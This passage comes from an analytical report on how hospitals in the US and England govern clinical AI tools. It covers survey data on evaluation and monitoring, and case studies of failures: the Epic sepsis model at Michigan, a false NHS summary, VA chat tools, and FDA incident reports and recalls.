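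According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the accuracy and bias questions were about evaluation with the hospital's own data, which is more demanding than reading the vendor's test results. But a hospital could answer yes after a single test before launch. Monitoring after launch was a separate question, and a hospital could answer yes to it without checking for bias. It is therefore unclear from the figures how many hospitals test for bias once a tool is in use, and 74% is probably too high an estimate.

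Published figures for monitoring after launch also differ, even when they come from the same survey. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives 58.1%, while Chang and colleagues' summary gives 79%. The lower figure matches the share of hospitals that monitor all or most of their models, and the higher one includes hospitals that monitor only a few.

Hospitals seem to be testing more of their models. From 2023 to 2024, the share that checked all or most models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and the share that did so for bias rose from 44% to 57%. The share that checked at least some models hardly changed, so most of the increase came from hospitals that were already testing some models and began testing more.

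Hospitals with fewer resources are less likely to test AI tools locally. *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, describes an analysis of the 2023 survey by Paige Nong and colleagues. In that analysis, local evaluation was more common at hospitals that had built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. The researchers suggest that other hospitals may skip it because of cost, a lack of technical skill or a belief that nobody requires it. Naming an owner might change that belief, but it would not lower the cost or supply the skill. For example, a rural hospital that buys a sepsis alert may have a committed doctor to own it but nobody who can extract the data she needs to test it.

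These results are also self-reported. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to represent the whole country, but weighting by size or location can't fully correct for hospitals that didn't respond because they had little to report.

In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report that 77% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and writes the note. The 2024 evaluation figures cover only predictive AI, so they don't measure how many hospitals check these notes.

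The number of tools also affects how many owners a hospital needs. Hospitals that reported using AI had an average of 9.4 of the 16 uses in the survey. If a clinician spent half a day a week overseeing each use, this would be nearly a full-time job. Some uses, such as billing, would not need a clinician, but others may involve several tools.

### Why American hospitals look better than English ones

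In the American survey, 79% of hospitals report monitoring AI after launch, while in England 70% of deployments have no safety case on record. These percentages are not directly comparable as measures of supervision, because the American one counts hospitals and the English one counts deployments. A hospital that documents and monitors only two of its ten tools would count as a "yes" in the American survey, but would add eight deployments to the English total without assurance.

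English organisations also had to report how many safety case reports they held, whereas American executives only had to say that evaluation took place. Some English hospitals may monitor their tools carefully without writing a safety case, and some American ones may count a vendor's quarterly summary as monitoring. A fair comparison would require the same evidence from both, such as the date of each AI tool's last audit, who did it and what changed as a result.

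### Comparing tools with and without an owner

None of these English or American studies compares patient outcomes for tools with and without a named owner. The English replies could be a starting point for that comparison. Oskrochi and colleagues have not published results for individual organisations because doing so might damage the organisations' reputations, but they say each organisation's answers should be available through its own freedom-of-information disclosures.

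Comparing the 13 fully compliant organisations with the 16 at the other extreme would not work, because both groups are mostly integrated care boards, with only five provider trusts in one and six in the other. Comparing trusts that use the same product would be better. Suppose 40 trusts use one prescribing system, and a clinical safety officer has approved a local safety case at 15 of them. If those 15 have fewer prescribing errors than the other 25, the product can't be the reason.

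If trusts with active safety officers have fewer prescribing errors, their management could be the reason, because a trust that completes its safety cases probably does other things well too. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing the change in each trust's error rate after its officer assessed the system with the change over the same period at trusts where no officer did. They would also have to count errors in a random sample of prescriptions, because incident reports could make trusts with active officers look worse.

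Even a clear result would apply mainly to the English role, because a named owner who audits a tool every month and can suspend it might prevent more harm.

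## Failures in use and who found them

Documented failures can show what a named clinical owner would have had to notice, and whether anyone else noticed it first. Three cases have detailed enough records for this: a sepsis model with two separate problems at the University of Michigan, an AI-written summary in the NHS, and chat tools at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

| Fault | Who noticed | How long it took | Who could stop the tool |
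|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts surged at Michigan in 2020 | Nurses | Less than four weeks | A governance committee |
| The same model missed most sepsis | Researchers | Published in June 2021, using data from December 2018 onwards | The same committee |
| A summary gave an NHS patient false diagnoses | The reviewer, then a nurse and the patient | Unknown | Presumably the practice |
| VA staff used chat tools for clinical work without safeguards | Inspectors | Three months from opening a review to issuing a warning | National VA leaders |

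None of the published accounts mentions a named clinical owner.

### Two problems with one sepsis model

Epic, a large supplier of electronic patient records, makes the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a score for each hospital patient every 15 minutes. Hospitals can set it to alert staff when the score is high. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. According to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, the hospital's clinical AI governing committee made the decision.

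In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted sepsis alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after it. The number of hospital patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, so a nurse with the same number of patients would have received more than twice as many alerts.

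Across the 24 hospitals, the daily total stayed flat for the first two weeks after the first case, began to rise in the third and jumped in the fourth, when Michigan acted. The nurses and the committee therefore responded within about two weeks of the increase, much faster than critics of committees would expect. A named owner could have saved at most a few days.

The nurses were right that the alerts had increased, but the alerts may have been correct. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and more of them may have had sepsis. Another possible explanation is *dataset shift*, in which a model becomes less accurate because its patients no longer resemble the ones its developers used. A model that learned to link fever with bacterial sepsis could easily wrongly flag patients who had a virus. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so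 they cannot tell these explanations apart. They add that even accurate alerts might have been of little use, because many sepsis protocols assume a bacterial infection.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out that hospitals generally expect clinicians to identify and report problems like this. That worked at Michigan because every extra alert interrupted someone.

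The model also had a problem that did not interrupt anyone. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested its accuracy in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis.

| | Hospitalisations |
|---|---|
| Score high enough for an alert | 6,971 (18% of all) |
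| Sepsis, with an alert | 843 (33% of sepsis cases) |
| Sepsis, without an alert | 1,709 (67% of sepsis cases) |
| Sepsis, with an alert and without timely antibiotics | 183 (7% of sepsis cases) |

Alerts fired at random on 18% of hospitalisations would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model did better than chance, but not by much. Given one hospitalisation with sepsis and one without, the model would score the sepsis patient higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the 843 sepsis patients it caught, 660 got antibiotics in time. An alert might have helped the other 183, or one in every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

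The committee paused the alerts because there were too many of them. The validation study appeared 14 months later, using data that end before the pandemic, and its most worrying result was that most patients with sepsis got no alert. People often merge these two events. DHInsights, for example, presents the suspension as a result of the study's findings.

Nurses could hardly have discovered from their own patients that the model missed most sepsis cases. A nurse who recognises sepsis unaided has no reason to check whether the software flagged the patient. An owner could have found out with little effort by reviewing a random sample of cases, since Michigan had about 240 a month. A sample of 100 would probably have included about 67 that the model had missed.

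The owner would first have had to decide what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's own, more favourable analysis was not wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model's performance also varies between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study that looked for the reasons in more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. An owner at another hospital therefore couldn't rely on either Michigan's result or Epic's.

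### The NHS summary

A healthy man in his mid-twenties in London got a letter inviting him to diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. He assumed it was an administrative error. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and together they found AI-generated summaries in his notes.

Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traces the diagnosis to a summary by Annie, a tool made by Anima Health. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary did not mention it. Instead, it described chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, and listed drugs with doses. It gave the hospital's name as "Health Hospital" and its address as 456 Care Road in "Health City".

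A person did check this summary. Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, told Fortune that a medical summariser at the general practice had spotted the mistake and started to correct it, but was then distracted and accidentally saved the original version. Noble called it a one-off human error. His statement is the best available account of what the reviewer did, but he was speaking for the side that made the mistake. Anima did not answer Fortune's questions, and the article cites no software log to confirm his account.

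If Noble is right, the reviewer doubted the output and rewrote it, but the correction never reached the record, so automation bias did not cause the failure. An experiment with planted errors would probably have counted the error as caught.

Before the error, an owner at the practice could have tested what happens when someone is interrupted halfway through an edit. The software could, for instance, prevent a summary from being filed until the reviewer has confirmed the final text. After the error, the owner could have searched every patient's record for "Health City". Without such a search, nobody can know that the error was a one-off. England's standards already require practices to have access to a clinical safety officer who could do this work, though few officers have much time for it.

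Annie was registered as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class. According to Nolan, a clinician has to review the output of such tools before it enters a patient's record. Noble did not say whether the summariser was a clinician.

The error was discovered because this patient knew he did not have diabetes and happened to see a nurse the next day. An NHS employee told Fortune that many elderly patients might never have realised there was a problem. A 75-year-old already taking several drugs could have accepted the diagnosis, and the next doctor to read the record might have treated him for it.

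### Chat tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs

Clinical staff in the VA's health system have two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. They paste in patient information and ask the tool to draft a note or summarise the patient's care. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) concludes that the department provided these tools for clinical work without oversight or safeguards.

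The VA was stricter with another product, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to consultations and drafts notes. It classed the scribe as "high-impact", which requires testing before launch, monitoring and human oversight. It did not class the chat tools this way, although staff used them for much the same job. Of 135 prompts staff had shared in an internal app, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes.

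VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go into a patient's record. The leaders also stressed the user's responsibility. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which in a clinic leaves the reviewing clinician as the only safeguard.

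The inspectors also searched the VA's incident reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. Errors involving AI could have gone unnoticed, because the VA's reporting form had no category for AI and nothing in a patient's record marked which text a chat tool had written. If a false line in an AI-written summary led to the wrong prescription, staff would probably report it as a medication error. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical documentation with a fabrication rate of 1.5%, in which 44% of the fabrications could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

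The VA's National Center for Patient Safety had noticed part of this. In 2025 it asked for AI to be added to the form's list of causes, but got no formal decision. Its AI lead tried to contact the digital health office and managed to get one meeting. The lead had the right concern but no power to act on it, and a named owner who has only a title is in the same position.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) began in October 2025, and the inspectors warned of a potential safety risk the following January. The VA then gave patient safety staff a seat on an AI subcommittee and agreed to work on adding AI to the form. In June the inspectors recommended that the VA define the permitted clinical uses and who oversees them, consider giving the chat tools the scribe's safeguards, and build AI into existing safety monitoring. The VA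 accepted the last two recommendations fully and the first in principle, with a target date of April 2027 for all three. The inspectors did not recommend suspending the tools in the meantime.

They documented a failure of oversight but did not identify any injured patients. An owner could have helped by challenging the search-engine comparison before launch. But one doctor would struggle to own a general-purpose chat tool, because each new prompt is in effect a new use with its own errors. The VA could instead approve a few uses, such as summarising a hospital stay with a tested prompt, and name an owner for each.

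### Why incident reports and recalls miss faults

National reporting systems have similar gaps. In the US, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that may involve their devices, and about malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 such reports for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). They also state that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but this can't be right, because the four largest product categories in their own table account for only 82%.

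Every report lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked the date. Two reports were classed as deaths, but the reporters did not attribute either death to the device.

Better forms would still miss many AI faults, because a single case often can't reveal them. Suppose a tool estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease, and the patient doesn't have it. That isn't a malfunction, since the estimate left a 20% chance of no disease. If the tool gives the same estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly too high, but none of the 70 individual errors proves it. The same applies to a tool that works badly for one ethnic group or gets worse as its patients change.

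Babic and colleagues add that doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it, and neither they nor the manufacturer would have a reason to file a report. An owner who reads the override record would at least see that doctors had stopped using the tool.

Public reports often give no warning of a recall, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled. For 22 of the 43, they found no matching entry in the FDA's database or the safety notices that 18 European countries publish. They searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some entries. The manufacturers could have learned of these faults from their own tests or from customers' complaints, but the study does not establish who found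 them.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) counted 182 recall events for 60 of 950 devices. Of these events, 43% came within a year of clearance. Half of the recalled devices had been on the market for at least 458 days, but the fault may not have gone unnoticed for that long, since a later update can introduce one. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), so an owner with limited time could sensibly audit those devices first.

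Lee and colleagues attributed 109 of the 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, based on the manufacturers' explanations. Ren and colleagues coded the problems described in reports and notices, and found that usage problems were the most common type among recalled devices. In one such problem, staff use the software in a way the manufacturer did not expect. Both findings can be true, because a device can have a usage problem on file and be recalled for something else. Hospitals are better placed than manufacturers to see usage problems, which happen on the ward.

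### Failures that nobody publishes

Hospitals seldom publish faults they catch early. If an owner notices in the first week that an alert misreads dialysis patients and gets it fixed, the only trace may be an email to the vendor. The failures that become public tend to be large, strange or the subject of an official inquiry. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) lists earlier NHS software failures of this kind, including a breast screening failure that affected 122,000 women and a coding error in a risk calculator that affected 270,000 people.

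These cases do not show that tools fail because they have no owner. If only one AI tool in ten has a named owner, about nine in ten failures will involve a tool without one, even if owners have no effect on the failure rate.
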